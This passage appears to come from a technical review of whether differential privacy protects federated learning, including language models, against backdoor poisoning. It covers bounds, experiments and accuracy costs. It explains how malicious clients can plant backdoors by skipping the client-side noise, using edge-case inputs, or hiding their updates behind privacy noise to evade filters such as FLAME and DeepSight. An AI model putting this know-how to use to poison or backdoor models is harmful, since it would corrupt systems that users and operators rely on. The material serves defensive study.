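In central differential privacy, the server clips each client's whole update and adds noise to the average, as in the formula above. This gives client-level privacy, but clients must trust the server because it receives their updates before adding the noise.

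In local differential privacy, each client adds noise during its own training. Naseri and colleagues used differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). For each example in a batch, the client computes the gradient, the change in parameters indicated by that example, and clips it to a bound. The client then averages the clipped gradients, adds Gaussian noise and takes one training step. The server receives only noisy updates, but the guarantee holds only at the level of individual training examples.

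A sample-level ε gives much less protection against poisoning than the same ε at client level, because a malicious client can poison every record it holds. If it holds 100 records, a sample-level ε of 0.1 guarantees no more than a client-level ε of 10. A client-level guarantee also covers each of the client's records with the same ε.

### The bound for k malicious clients

A limit on poisoning follows directly from the definition of differential privacy. Let p₀ be the probability that training without any malicious client produces a model with the backdoor behaviour, and let pₖ be the same probability after k malicious clients join. One added client changes the dataset by one element, so with a client-level guarantee

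p₁ ≤ e^ε · p₀ + δ.

Adding another malicious client multiplies the bound by e^ε again and adds another δ:

p₂ ≤ e^ε · p₁ + δ ≤ e^(2ε) · p₀ + (1 + e^ε) · δ.

After k steps this becomes

pₖ ≤ e^(kε) · p₀ + δ · (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1).

This is the group form of differential privacy. The bound holds even if the malicious clients coordinate and send any updates they like. The same inequality applies to the attack success rate averaged over training runs, because that rate lies between 0 and 1.

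The factor e^(kε) grows exponentially with the number of malicious clients. Suppose that without an attack the model would show the backdoor behaviour with a probability of 0.5%, and ignore δ for now:

| ε | Malicious clients (k) | Factor e^(kε) | Upper bound with the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 2.7 | 1.4% |
| 1 | 5 | 148 | 74% |
| 1 | 10 | 22,026 | none (above 100%) |
| 3 | 1 | 20 | 10% |
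| 3 | 2 | 403 | none (above 100%) |

These are worst cases, and a real attack may achieve much less. In this example, the bound stops being informative once kε exceeds about 5.3, the natural logarithm of 200.

It is safe to ignore δ only when δ is very small. For ε = 1 and k = 5, the second term of the formula is about 86 times δ. With δ = 0.00001, this term adds less than 0.1 percentage points to the bound. With δ = 0.0029, a value researchers have used for 200 clients, it raises the bound by 25 points, from 74% to 99%.

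Here, k is the total number of malicious clients that take part at any point in training, regardless of their share of the population. If 0.1% of the phones in a system of ten million are malicious and all of them take part, k is 10,000. To keep kε below 5.3, ε would then have to be about 0.0005.

The parameter ε also covers the whole training, and every round adds to it. Naseri and colleagues argue that weak differential privacy therefore gives no useful privacy, because by simple addition, a mechanism with ε per round reaches rε after r rounds. At 0.1 per round, the total would be 30 after 300 rounds. More careful accounting gives a smaller total, especially when the server draws clients at random, because a client can't influence a round it is not part of. *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives a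 sample-level example in which the server draws 10 of 30 clients per round. With the same noise, ε after 200 rounds is 0.87 if the calculation includes the random draw and 2.70 if it doesn't.

### Certified predictions

Xie and colleagues turned the group bound into a certificate for single predictions. Training with noise is random, so they consider the model's confidence in each class averaged over many training runs. Let A be the class with the highest average confidence F_A for some input, and B the runner-up with F_B, both without an attack. Ignoring δ, k malicious clients can divide F_A by at most e^(kε) and multiply F_B by at most e^(kε). Class A therefore stays ahead as long as

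k < ln(F_A/F_B) / (2ε).

For an input with average confidences of 95% and 5%, the limit is 2.3 when ε = 0.63, so the prediction is safe from two malicious clients. Halving ε would raise the limit to 4.7 if the confidences stayed the same. But a smaller ε requires more noise, which lowers the model's confidence. If the confidences became 80% and 20%, the limit would be 2.2, and the prediction would still be safe from only two malicious clients.

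Xie and colleagues saw this tradeoff in their experiments. They could certify predictions against the largest number of malicious clients when ε was about 0.63 on handwritten digits, 0.15 on CIFAR-10 photographs and 0.22 on tweets, and against fewer when ε was smaller or larger. On the digits, the maximum was about four malicious clients out of 200, and the model had 97% accuracy on ordinary inputs.

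Protection against four malicious clients out of 200 is modest, and the setting was favourable. The main experiments only required the model to distinguish zeros from ones in images of digits, and aeroplanes from birds in photographs. The training images were spread evenly over the clients, and the certified number fell when the data were non-iid. Four is also the largest number of malicious clients for which at least one test input kept its certificate, so most inputs may have had less protection. Part of the limit comes from δ. With δ = 0.0029 and ε = 0.63, the full formula gives at most 4.5, even for a model that is always completely certain.

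The certificate also applies to the average prediction of many models, which Xie and colleagues estimated by training 1,000 models, so a company that trains and releases one model does not get quite the same assurance. Because the limit depends on the ratio of F_A to F_B, it is lowest for inputs on which the model is unsure. These are likely to include the rare inputs that edge-case attackers choose.

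Xie and colleagues also bound the attacker's loss, which measures how far the model is from doing what the attacker wants. Ignoring δ, k malicious clients can't reduce the average loss below e^(−kε) times its value without an attack. With k = 5, this guarantees that at least 61% of the loss remains when ε = 0.1, but only 0.7% when ε = 1. For a given loss without an attack, a smaller ε always improves the bound, even if the model becomes less accurate on ordinary inputs.

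They also compared sample-level and client-level guarantees on the digits at an ε of about 0.4. Client-level privacy allowed certificates against about five malicious clients, who together could hold roughly 1,250 poisoned images, while sample-level privacy allowed certificates against about 12 poisoned images. The comparison is rough because the client-level experiment had 200 clients and the sample-level one had ten, but that alone is unlikely to explain a hundredfold difference.

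### Does a little noise suffice in practice?

Sun and colleagues provided the strongest early evidence for weak differential privacy in 2019. In their experiments on the EMNIST handwriting data, one of the 30 clients in every round was malicious, knew the clipping bound and kept its updates within it. Clipping at a bound of S = 3 largely stopped the attack and had almost no effect on main-task accuracy, as expected, since most honest updates were already shorter than that. Clipping at S = 5 alone did not stop the attack, but adding noise weakened the backdoor with little harm to the main task.

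Sun and colleagues wrote that their attack might not be the best possible under a length limit, and that an attacker who expected to take part in several rounds might find a better strategy. They also gave no method for choosing S and σ.

In 2020 Wang and colleagues tested an attack on the same handwriting data with nearly the same goal, to make the model read sevens as ones. But their sevens came from nineteenth- and twentieth-century Swedish church records, and no honest client had any like them. The malicious client took part in only one round in ten, and the server clipped updates at S = 2, a tighter bound than Sun and colleagues had needed. An attacker who kept the malicious model close to the global model still planted the backdoor. Similar attacks on CIFAR-10 and on tweets succeeded against every defence in the study, including weak differential privacy. Clipping slowed attackers who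 only poisoned their data, but they still succeeded if they took part often enough.

These results are compatible. In the experiments of Sun and colleagues, honest training also worked against the backdoor, so a little noise could be enough to defeat it. With edge-case inputs, there is little or no honest training to counteract the backdoor alongside the noise. When Wang and colleagues gave honest clients half of the rare examples, correctly labeled, the attack became weaker but remained fairly strong.

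Stronger noise did stop the edge-case backdoor in one of their experiments on CIFAR-10, at a cost in accuracy that was greatest on the rare inputs. What Wang and colleagues disproved is the claim that noise too small to harm the model is generally enough. (Their list of settings gives three different values of σ, from 0.001 to 0.005, for the same task, apparently by mistake, so it is unclear how much noise some of the attacks survived.)

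Naseri and colleagues then tested whether noise with a real privacy guarantee works better. They repeated the setup of Sun and colleagues with 2,400 clients on EMNIST and added three other datasets. Training lasted 300 rounds, with one malicious client in each round. The backdoors used a single white pixel on the digits, red cars on CIFAR-10, sentences about London on Reddit and the phrase "I feel great" in tweets. The table shows attack success rates in percent. The Reddit figures are ranges because the attacker used three sentences.

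| Defence | EMNIST | CIFAR-10 | Reddit | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88 | 90 | 78–83 | 95 |
| Clipping alone | 37 | 26 | 60–70 | 43 |
| Weak differential privacy | 16 | 14 | 55–60 | 35 |
| Noise from all clients (sample-level) | 10 (ε = 3) | 10 (ε = 2.5) | 43–55 (ε = 1.7) | 20 (ε = 1.9) |
| Noise from the server (client-level) | 6 (ε = 3) | 8 (ε = 2.8) | 39–50 (ε = 1.2) | 15 (ε = 2.2) |

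Server noise with a moderate ε gave the lowest attack success on all four datasets, though it reduced accuracy more than weak differential privacy did. On Reddit, the attacks still worked about half the time.

The rest of their results make it doubtful that ε itself explains the protection. With ε = 8 on EMNIST, server noise left attack success at 38%, no better than clipping alone and much worse than weak differential privacy. With ε = 6 on CIFAR-10, it left 48%, compared with 26% for clipping alone. Yet Naseri and colleagues say weak differential privacy has the larger ε and therefore the weaker guarantee. A likely explanation is that ε depends on the ratio of the noise to the clipping bound. A loose bound with a lot of noise can have the same ε as a tight bound with little noise, and the tight bound may be what stops the attack. Clipping alone at S = 3 reduced attack success on EMNIST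 to 7%, almost as low as server noise with ε = 3.

The experiments don't test the theoretical bound either, because the value of ε relies on clients being selected at random, and the attacker was put into every round. Each round included only about ten of 51,548 clients, so a client drawn at random would hardly ever appear twice, let alone 300 times. If the bound did apply, one malicious client at ε = 1.2 could raise the average success rate to at most 3.3 times its level without an attack, plus δ. The 39% to 50% success rate on Reddit would then mean that the model completed the attacker's sentences with the chosen words at least 12% of the time without any attack, which seems unlikely.

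Noise can also help when the guarantee is too weak to be useful. In another experiment, all 100 clients took part in every round and ten of them were malicious. Server noise with ε = 3 reduced attack success on EMNIST from 67% to 20%, even though the factor e^(kε) in the bound was about ten trillion. The experiment shows this protection against only one attack, and a different attack could defeat it. Naseri and colleagues describe their attacks as unconstrained and did not test edge-case attackers who adapt to the clipping bound, so their results do not answer Wang and colleagues' objection.

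Researchers still use weak differential privacy as a baseline when testing new attacks. *DOPA* (2025), which presents backdoor attacks from a single client, uses it with S = 1 and σ = 0.0015. At these settings, one client could shift the model by more than σ unless each round included at least about 670 clients. Surviving this level of noise is therefore little evidence that an attack would survive differential privacy with a useful ε.

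### Clients that skip the noise

When clients are supposed to add the noise themselves, a malicious client can leave it out. Naseri and colleagues tested this case by having only honest clients apply DP-SGD, and the attacks succeeded more often than with no defence.

The missing noise is only a small part of the reason. Suppose each of 30 clients adds independent noise with standard deviation s to its update. The noise in the average then has standard deviation 0.18s. If six malicious clients add none, it falls to 0.16s, so the global model is still almost as noisy. The missing clipping matters more. A client that skips DP-SGD can train on poisoned examples without limiting their gradients and send an update of any length, while clipping weakens the honest clients' updates and noise makes them less accurate. The privacy guarantee limits a record's influence only if somebody clips that record's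 gradient, so here it places no limit on the attacker.

The sample-level certificates of Xie and colleagues therefore apply only if malicious clients follow the privacy protocol and attack only by poisoning their data. Xie and colleagues argue that this is realistic because devices often run a fixed training program that the user can't easily change. The assumption is reasonable for someone who feeds bad data to an ordinary phone app, but it fails for an attacker who controls the device, which is the kind of attacker most backdoor research assumes.

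*Your Privacy My Cloak* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes attackers who can bypass DP-SGD from those who can't. It tested sample-level noise with ε = 1 on handwritten digits. The server drew 30 of 120 clients per round, and 20% of participants were malicious. The noise greatly weakened the backdoor when malicious clients lacked the system privileges to switch off DP-SGD. Attack success recovered when they could bypass it, although their updates became easier to distinguish from honest ones. In this experiment, earlier claims that differential privacy makes federated learning robust therefore hold only for attackers who can't alter the training software.

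An attacker can't avoid noise that the server adds, because the server clips the update after receiving it and adds the noise after averaging. In Xie and colleagues' client-level experiments, multiplying malicious updates by 50 or 100 made little difference to the attack. Their client-level guarantee holds even if malicious clients ignore every instruction, provided that the server honestly clips the updates and adds the noise. But clients must then send their updates to the server without noise, and the main reason for adding noise on the client's side is to avoid that.

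## How much accuracy does the noise cost, and on whose data?

The noise a server adds affects honest clients' contributions as well as the attacker's. It enters every parameter of the model, while the attacker only needs to push the model steadily in one direction. Noise strong enough to overwhelm that push tends to do far more damage to everything else the model has learned.

### A steady push against random noise

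Suppose the server draws 100 clients per round, ten of them malicious. Suppose also that those ten all send the same update in every round, at the clipping bound S = 1, and that honest clients do nothing to correct the backdoor. The malicious clients then shift the average by 10 · 1/100 = 0.1 per round, which adds up to 10 after 100 rounds.

The noise partly cancels out across rounds. Each round adds an independent random amount with standard deviation σ along the attacker's direction, so the total after 100 rounds has a standard deviation of only √100 · σ = 10σ. For the noise to match the attacker's shift of 10, σ has to be about 1.

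In a model with 2.7 million parameters, one round of such noise has a length of about √2,700,000 ≈ 1,640, while the average of the clipped updates has a length of at most 1. Even σ = 0.01 produces noise of length 16 per round, and after 100 rounds that noise amounts to a hundredth of the attacker's shift.

More generally, k malicious clients among n shift the model by up to TkS/n in T rounds, and the noise along their direction grows to σ√T. The two are equal when

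σ = √T · kS/n,

so the server needs twice as much noise to match an attack that lasts four times as long.

This is an illustration, not a model of real training. Honest clients do correct the model, and a backdoor may stop working long before the noise matches the whole shift. But the example explains why accuracy suffers. Near a well-trained model, the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) is roughly bowl-shaped. If hᵢ is the curvature of the bowl in parameter i, noise raises the expected loss by about

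½σ² · (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₚ).

Every parameter that matters to the model adds to this sum, whether or not it has anything to do with the backdoor.

Training with noise can work because honest clients also push the model steadily in the same direction wherever they agree. In the example, 90 honest clients who agreed completely would shift the model by 0.9 per round, nine times as far as the malicious ones. But a pattern that appears in the data of only ten honest clients gets no more support than the backdoor does, so noise that hides the backdoor will also hide that pattern.

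### What the noise cost in experiments

Nguyen and colleagues compared FLAME with other defences, including clipping and noise. On CIFAR-10, clipping and noise removed the backdoor, but accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 92.2% for training without an attack or a defence. On smart-home traffic (IoT-Traffic), accuracy was 82.3% instead of 100%, and the attack still succeeded 14.8% of the time. On Reddit, accuracy was 18.9% instead of 22.7%, and the attack succeeded 14.0% of the time.

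The noise removed 17% of the model's original accuracy on Reddit, compared with 14% on CIFAR-10 and 18% on IoT-Traffic, so the Reddit loss is proportionally similar to the others even though it is small in percentage points. On two of the three datasets, the noise lowered accuracy this much and was still too weak to remove the backdoor. The comparison reports one result per dataset for a method that competes with the paper's own, so better tuning might have lost less accuracy. Tuning is unlikely to have solved the problem, however, because the paper's separate measurements on IoT-Traffic show that removing the backdoor with noise alone lowers accuracy even more.

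Naseri and colleagues measured accuracy and attack success in the same experiments. The table shows main-task accuracy in percent, with one malicious client in every round.

| Defence | EMNIST | CIFAR-10 | Reddit | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92 | 84 | 19 | 80 |
| Noise from all clients, smaller ε | 62 or 69 (ε = 3) | 67 (ε = 2.5) | 15 (ε = 1.7) | 58 (ε = 1.9) |
| Noise from all clients, larger ε | 82 (ε = 7.5) | 79 (ε = 7) | – | – |
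| Noise from the server, smaller ε | 78 (ε = 3) | 78 (ε = 2.8) | 16 (ε = 1.2) | 55 (ε = 2.2) |
| Noise from the server, larger ε | 83 (ε = 8) | 82 (ε = 6) | – | – |

The paper reports both 62% and 69% for the same setting on EMNIST. Results were worst on the tweets, where the model only had to decide whether a tweet was positive or negative, so 55% is not much better than random guessing.

Relaxing the privacy guarantee recovered a little accuracy but removed most of the protection against backdoors. When the server added the noise, the larger ε raised accuracy by five points on EMNIST and four on CIFAR-10, but attack success rose from under 10% to 38% on EMNIST and 48% on CIFAR-10.

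Against this attack, the noise may not have been worth the loss in accuracy. On EMNIST, clipping alone at S = 3 protected the model almost as well as server noise with ε = 3, and kept accuracy about twelve points higher, at around 90%. Any argument for adding noise therefore has to depend on attacks that still work under a tight clipping bound.

They describe the accuracy loss on Reddit as very small and connect this with the large number of participants. But server noise reduced the Reddit model's accuracy by 16% in relative terms, about the same as on EMNIST and more than on CIFAR-10. The server also sampled only about ten Reddit users per round. A large population helps the privacy accounting because each user rarely takes part, but it dilutes the noise only if more users take part in each round.

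### Rare data lose more

Overall accuracy can hide a much larger loss for a small group. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) demonstrated this in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, using MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They cut the number of eights in the training data from 5,851 to 500 and left roughly 6,000 of every other digit. They trained one network normally and another with DP-SGD at ε = 6.23, both without separate clients.

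Normal training reached 99% accuracy on twos and 97% on eights. DP-SGD reached 98% on twos but only 77% on eights. With clipping alone or noise alone, accuracy on eights was 93%, so most of the 20-point drop came from combining the two.

The reason is that each batch of 256 images contained only two or three eights, compared with about 28 of any other digit. Because the network classified eights poorly, their gradients were much longer. In the DP-SGD run, the average gradient for eights had a length of 170 at first and 110 after 60 passes through the data, compared with 23 and 11 for the common digits. Clipping at S = 1 reduced them all to the same length, which removed most of the extra correction needed for eights.

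Clipping limited the combined push on the network to 2 or 3 from the two or three eights in a batch, and to 28 from the 28 images of a common digit. The noise along any one direction had a standard deviation of 0.8, which is about a third of the largest possible push from the eights but only 3% of that from a common digit. The long gradients of the eights could outweigh the noise if they weren't clipped, and even short gradients could gradually add up if there were no noise.

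More training didn't close the gap. Larger batches narrowed it, but they also raised ε. When Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov left only 50 images of the digit 8 in the data, the network couldn't learn to recognize it at all with ε below 10.

They found the same pattern in less artificial data. When they used DP-SGD to train a gender classifier on 29,500 lighter-skinned faces and 500 darker-skinned ones, it lost more accuracy on the darker-skinned faces. In a test with 60,000 tweets in standard American English and 1,000 in African-American English, the private models classified the sentiment of the standard American English tweets almost perfectly and did much worse on the others. To make this task learnable, they had added an emoji that gave away the answer for 90% of the tweets, so the result is weak evidence about real sentiment analysis. On photographs of plants and animals, the private model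 nearly matched the ordinary one on large classes and fell behind on small ones. Reptiles were an exception, since both models recognised them well even though they were fairly rare.

Only one of their experiments used federated learning, and its results are less clear. They trained a word-prediction model on the posts of 80,000 Reddit users, with 100 users per round. The private models reached over 18% accuracy, close to the ordinary model's 18.3%, but needed two to three times as many rounds. Users with vocabularies of 500 to 1,000 words did worse with the private model, while users with large vocabularies did about equally well with either. They claim in the introduction that users with bigger vocabularies lose the most, but this result doesn't really support that.

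The noise in that experiment was also very weak. With S = 10 and 100 clients per round, one client could shift the average by 0.1, and σ was 0.001, a hundredth of that. Noise this small is closer to weak differential privacy than to a useful guarantee. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out that simple texts produce short, similar updates, which survive clipping and reinforce one another. Texts with rarer words produce longer updates, which clipping shortens.

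Small groups do not always lose the most accuracy under differential privacy. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) reports a test in which accuracy fell by 7 points on well-represented classes and by 68 on an underrepresented one, but its results on Adult and Dutch, two datasets about people, were mixed. In one comparison, men lost more accuracy than women, even though the model without privacy had been less accurate for women. The paper suggests that the loss depends on the size of a group, the complexity of its data, the type of model and the privacy method.

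One proposed remedy is to clip each group at a different bound. *SoK: Taming the Triangle* (2023), a survey of fairness and privacy in machine learning, reports that such methods reduced the inequality in experiments but don't guarantee it. They would be awkward to use against backdoors because the server doesn't know which clients hold rare data. If it allowed larger updates from clients who claimed to hold such data, malicious clients could claim it too.

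Edge-case backdoors resemble honest clients' rare data: few clients contribute either, the model handles both badly at first, and both produce large gradients. Both clipping and noise respond to these properties, not to the client's intent. As this would suggest, accuracy fell most on rare inputs when Wang and colleagues added enough noise to stop an edge-case backdoor.

### More clients per round

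Noise need not ruin a model if enough clients take part in each round. The server can add noise to the *sum* of the updates and then divide by the number of clients. If the noise in the sum has standard deviation zS, where z is called the noise multiplier, the average contains noise of only

σ = zS/n.

With z = 1 and S = 1, σ is 0.01 for 100 clients and 0.0001 for 10,000. The privacy guarantee depends on z and on how often each client takes part, so a server with more clients per round can offer the same guarantee with less noise in the model.

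Noise can lower accuracy substantially when there are few clients. In privacy experiments with only four clients, Naseri and colleagues found that server noise with ε = 5.8 lowered accuracy from 82% to 69% on images in 100 classes, from 84% to 70% on shopping records and from 56% to 45% on hospital records. With ten clients, a model that classified faces by gender reached only 57% accuracy at ε = 4.7, but 83% at ε = 8.1. A group of hospitals training a model together is more like these experiments than like a network of millions of phones.

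Google does have millions of phones. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, describe more than twenty models that they trained and deployed in Gboard, Google's phone keyboard. At least 6,500 phones took part in each round, with z = 7. For seven models that re-rank candidate words during typing, ε was between 5.13 and 9.56, with δ = 10⁻¹⁰. For the models that predict the next word, they give the guarantee as ρ, the parameter of a related definition called zero-concentrated differential privacy. It ranged from 0.25 to 1.86, and smaller is again stronger. (The seven re-ranking models had a ρ between 0.32 and 0.99.)

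In live tests on users in the United States, Brazil and India, Xu and colleagues found that private next-word models performed about as well as the non-private neural networks they were to replace. Users picked the suggested words between 0.39% less often and 0.19% more often, and accuracy rose by 0.11% to 0.40%. In five European markets, accuracy rose by 7.7% to 12.5%, but there the private networks replaced an older and simpler kind of model. Xu and colleagues also pretrained the new models on public web text, which saved about 1,000 rounds of private training in one comparison. The tests therefore don't isolate the effect of the noise, but they show that a private model can be good enough to deploy.

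Smaller language communities got weaker privacy guarantees instead. The next-word model for Portugal had an estimated population of 830,000 devices, so the same phones had to take part more often, up to eight times in 530 rounds. Its ρ was 1.86, the weakest guarantee of all the next-word models. One of the American models, with a population of about 15 million, had a ρ of 0.25.

Better ways of generating noise have since improved the tradeoff between privacy and accuracy. Gboard's training algorithm correlates the noise across rounds, so that noise added in one round partly cancels noise from earlier ones. McMahan, Xu and Zhang (2024), in *A Hassle-free Algorithm for Private Learning in Practice*, report that a newer pattern of correlation lowered ρ from 0.52 to 0.24 for a production model, with all other settings unchanged. That pattern uses a lot of memory, and engineers must estimate the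 length of training in advance. McMahan, Xu and Zhang introduce a mechanism without these drawbacks that they found nearly as good, including on four language-model tasks in Google's production system.

### Does a larger round also stop backdoors?

To test the effect of round size, Xu and colleagues compared training with 500 phones per round and z = 0.54 to training with 6,500 phones and z = 7 on more than three keyboard tasks. Final accuracy was similar, or slightly better with more phones. This makes sense because z/n is almost the same in both cases, so the model receives almost the same amount of noise. The table shows what a malicious client could do in each case, in multiples of the clipping bound S and ignoring the correlation between rounds.

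| | 500 phones, z = 0.54 | 6,500 phones, z = 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in each parameter of the average | 0.0011 | 0.0011 |
| Largest shift by one malicious client | 0.0020 | 0.00015 |
| Largest shift if 1% of clients are malicious | 0.010 | 0.010 |

The larger round helps against a single malicious client, whose shift falls from nearly twice the noise to a seventh of it. But if the attacker controls a fixed *share* of the phones, the number of malicious clients grows with the round, and their combined shift stays about nine times as large as the noise. Adding clients to each round therefore reduces the accuracy lost to protecting privacy, but not the accuracy that would be lost by adding enough noise to hide this kind of attacker.

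How much this matters depends on which attacker is realistic. One percent of the 4.2 million devices behind the Spanish model would be 42,000 phones, which is a lot to compromise. An attacker with 1,000 phones would have one or two in an average round, and their combined shift would be about a quarter of the noise. But the attacker could push in the same direction every round, and the noise would cancel faster than in the earlier example because it is correlated across rounds. This cancellation protects accuracy, but it also leaves less noise to counter an attacker who persists. If the server generates correlated noise with a binary tree, as Gboard's algorithm did in 2023, the total noise after 1,000 rounds is the sum of at most ten random draws, so its standard deviation is at most about 3.2 times that of one draw. With independent noise of the same size in every round, the standard deviation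 would be about 32 times that of one draw. The comparison is rough because the two methods need different amounts of noise for the same privacy guarantee.

The formal guarantee adds little here. Even at ε = 5.13, the strongest value reported for the re-ranking models, the group bound allows one malicious client to make a backdoor up to 169 times as likely.

The privacy guarantee also assumes that clients follow the rules. Xu and colleagues state that theirs holds for "all well-behaved clients". In their algorithm, each phone clips its own update, and a timer on the phone limits how often it takes part. A malicious client could ignore both limits unless the server enforced them separately. For the two next-word models trained with secure aggregation, the server had access only to sums, so it couldn't simply measure each update and clip it again.

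*Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, 2023) presents the whole Gboard effort as a way to protect what users type. The engineers did not choose these settings to stop backdoors, so none of this is a criticism of Gboard's privacy protection. Xu and colleagues recommend starting with the largest noise multiplier that still meets the accuracy target in a small simulation, then increasing the multiplier and the number of clients together until they reach the privacy target. The accuracy target therefore determines how much noise ends up in the model, and the live tests measured typing quality, not resistance to attack.

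## Does privacy noise make malicious updates harder to detect?

A server that can't add enough noise to stop a backdoor without losing too much accuracy might also use a filter. How well the two defenses work together depends on which comes first. In FLAME, the server filters the updates before adding noise, so the noise from that round can't interfere with the filter. When clients add noise during their own training, as in DP-SGD, the server has to filter updates that already contain noise, which may hide the differences the filter is meant to detect.

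### What noise does to similarity

Suppose two updates u and v each have length g, and their cosine similarity is c, so u · v = c·g². Each client adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each of the d parameters.

1. The two noise vectors have no direction in common, so on average the product u · v stays at c·g².
2. The noise is almost at right angles to the update and has a squared length of about σ²d. The squared length of each update therefore grows from g² to about g² + σ²d.
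3. Dividing the product by the new squared length gives an expected similarity of about

c · g² / (g² + σ²d).

If the noise is ten times as long as the update, σ²d is 100g² and the similarity shrinks by a factor of 101. A similarity of 0.9 between two malicious updates becomes about 0.009, and a similarity of 0.3 between a malicious and an honest update becomes about 0.003, so the gap between them falls from 0.6 to about 0.006.

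A filter with a fixed threshold, such as a similarity above 0.5, would find nothing. But a filter that compares similarities with each other could still work if the gap is large compared with the random variation. The cosine similarity of two random directions in d dimensions varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√d. In a small model with 10,000 parameters, the standard deviation is 0.01, which is large enough to hide a gap of 0.006. In a network with 2.7 million parameters, it is 0.0006, so the same gap is about ten standard deviations and easy to detect.

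The server can also average each client's similarity to many others. The scatter is uncorrelated between pairs, so averaging over 100 other clients reduces it to a tenth of that in a single similarity. Even in the small model, the gap would then be six times the scatter.

Noise can still mask malicious updates in large models, because the noise in each parameter usually stays the same as a model grows, so the total length of the noise grows with √d. A client that wanted to hide its whole update from the server would need a σ about as large as g. With 2.7 million parameters, the noise would be about 1,600 times as long as the update, and the gap would be about 1/2,700 of the scatter. The server would have to average over more than seven million pairs to reduce the scatter to the size of the gap. Sample-level noise is weaker than this, so how much it hides has to be measured.

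### Malicious clients that leave the noise out

If only honest clients add noise, the similarity between two malicious updates stays at 0.9, while the similarity between a malicious and an honest update drops to about 0.03. The malicious updates then stand out as a tight group. Whether this helps the server depends on the filter, because some filters penalize a tight minority and others favor it.

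Krum can rank malicious updates ahead of honest ones when only the honest clients add noise. Suppose 6 of 30 clients are malicious and the honest clients' noise is ten times as long as their updates. If g is the length of an honest update before noise, the squared distance is about 0.2g² between two malicious updates, 101g² between a malicious and an honest one, and 200g² between two honest ones. Krum adds up the squared distances from each update to its 22 nearest neighbours, which gives about 1,700g² for a malicious update and 3,800g² for an honest one. Lower totals rank higher, so all six malicious updates rank ahead of every honest one.

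### Six filters on noisy updates

Li and colleagues also tested six filters against malicious clients that add the noise and malicious clients that skip it, using non-iid data and several values of ε. They poisoned half of each malicious client's data. They measured retention rates as well as attack success, since a filter that discards updates at random can lower attack success without detecting anything.

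The experiments used FLAME, a version of Krum given the true number of malicious clients, and four newer defences. DeepSight compares how the local models behave, including their predictions. MESAS applies six statistical measures to the updates. FreqFed converts each update into frequency components and clusters the main ones. FLShield has other clients evaluate candidate models on their own data.

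The table gives results in percent for ε = 5. In each round, 6 of the 30 clients were malicious. About half of each client's data came from one class. Retention rates are for malicious and honest updates, in that order.

| Defence | Attack success, noise skipped | Retained | Attack success, noise added | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | – | 97 | – |
| DeepSight | 11 | 4 / 100 | 96 | 100 / 100 |
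| FLAME | 11 | 2 / 70 | 69 | 37 / 59 |
| MESAS | 100 | 89 / 95 | 80 | 88 / 78 |
| FLShield | 92 | 45 / 44 | 82 | 37 / 40 |
| Krum | 100 | 98 / 42 | 77 | 36 / 57 |
| FreqFed | 100 | 98 / 42 | 12 | 7 / 69 |

(An attack success rate of 11% probably means no backdoor at all, if the test includes the roughly one in ten digits that really belong to the attacker's class.)

DeepSight shows the masking effect most clearly. When malicious clients added no noise, it removed nearly all of their updates and no honest ones, but it accepted every update once they added noise too. FLAME also did much worse with the added noise, although it still removed malicious updates more often than honest ones. FreqFed improved instead. Attack success fell from 100% to 12% when malicious clients added noise, because the filter had been keeping their tightly grouped noiseless updates and discarding honest ones. Krum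 also improved, though less, presumably for the same reason.

None of the six defenses kept attack success low both when malicious clients followed the privacy protocol and when they didn't. This is a problem because the server can't control which they do.

### How much noise it takes

The results depend heavily on the amount of noise. At ε = 10, which means less noise, FLAME kept only 10% of the noisy malicious updates, and the attack's success rate fell from 69% to 13%. With Krum, the success rate fell from 77% to 41%. DeepSight still let almost every update through, and the attack succeeded 97% of the time.

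At ε = 1 the noise was about four times as strong as at ε = 5, and FreqFed lost its advantage. It kept 42% of malicious updates and 56% of honest ones, and attack success rose to 61%. FLAME and Krum had almost the same retention rates. Noise can therefore mask malicious updates from FreqFed too, although FreqFed tolerates more noise than FLAME does. A filter that picked 16 of the 30 updates at random would keep 53% of each kind, so some difference between malicious and honest updates seems to have remained detectable even at ε = 1.

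This fits what Li and colleagues found when they compared pairs of updates. Without noise, pairs of malicious updates were very similar, pairs of honest updates were moderately similar, and mixed pairs were the least similar. With noise, all three kinds of pair had similarities near zero, and their distances overlapped. This overlap defeats filters that need clearly separated groups, but the calculation with averages shows that malicious updates can still be detectable when single pairs overlap.

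The value of ε alone doesn't determine how well noise hides malicious updates, so a server operator who knows only ε can't tell whether a filter will work. With ε still at 5, doubling the clipping bound from 10 to 20 doubled the noise, and the success rate of attacks by malicious clients that added noise rose from 12% to 86% against FreqFed and from 69% to 90% against FLAME.

The effect of noise also depends on the data. When clients held identically distributed digits, FLAME kept just 2% of the noisy malicious updates at ε = 5 and the attack failed. At this noise level, the combination of noise and varied honest data got malicious updates past FLAME. On tweets, noise at ε = 5 made little difference to most of the filters. With or without it, FLAME removed 99% of malicious updates and DeepSight removed none. But the tweet models mostly reached between 55% and 65% accuracy on a task with two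 possible answers, so those results are weak evidence of how the filters would perform on a model anyone would use.

Filtering noisy updates also lowers accuracy. Each client's noise is independent, so averaging 30 updates cancels much of it. If a filter keeps only 16, the average has about 37% more noise. At ε = 1, accuracy with noisy malicious clients was 79% without a filter, but 65% with Krum, 64% with FreqFed and 55% with FLAME, which adds noise of its own. Accuracy with FLShield was 11%, so its reported 91% attack success probably comes from a model that gives the attacker's answer to almost every image.

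### Countermeasures and their costs

Li and colleagues also show that coordinated malicious clients can deliberately hide behind this noise, with an average attack success rate of 90.3% across four datasets and the six defences. That average includes some barely usable models. On CIFAR-10, they set ε to 20 to preserve accuracy, but accuracy was still only between 26% and 36% in several of their tests without a filter. However, the attack also succeeded on the digit models, which worked much better.

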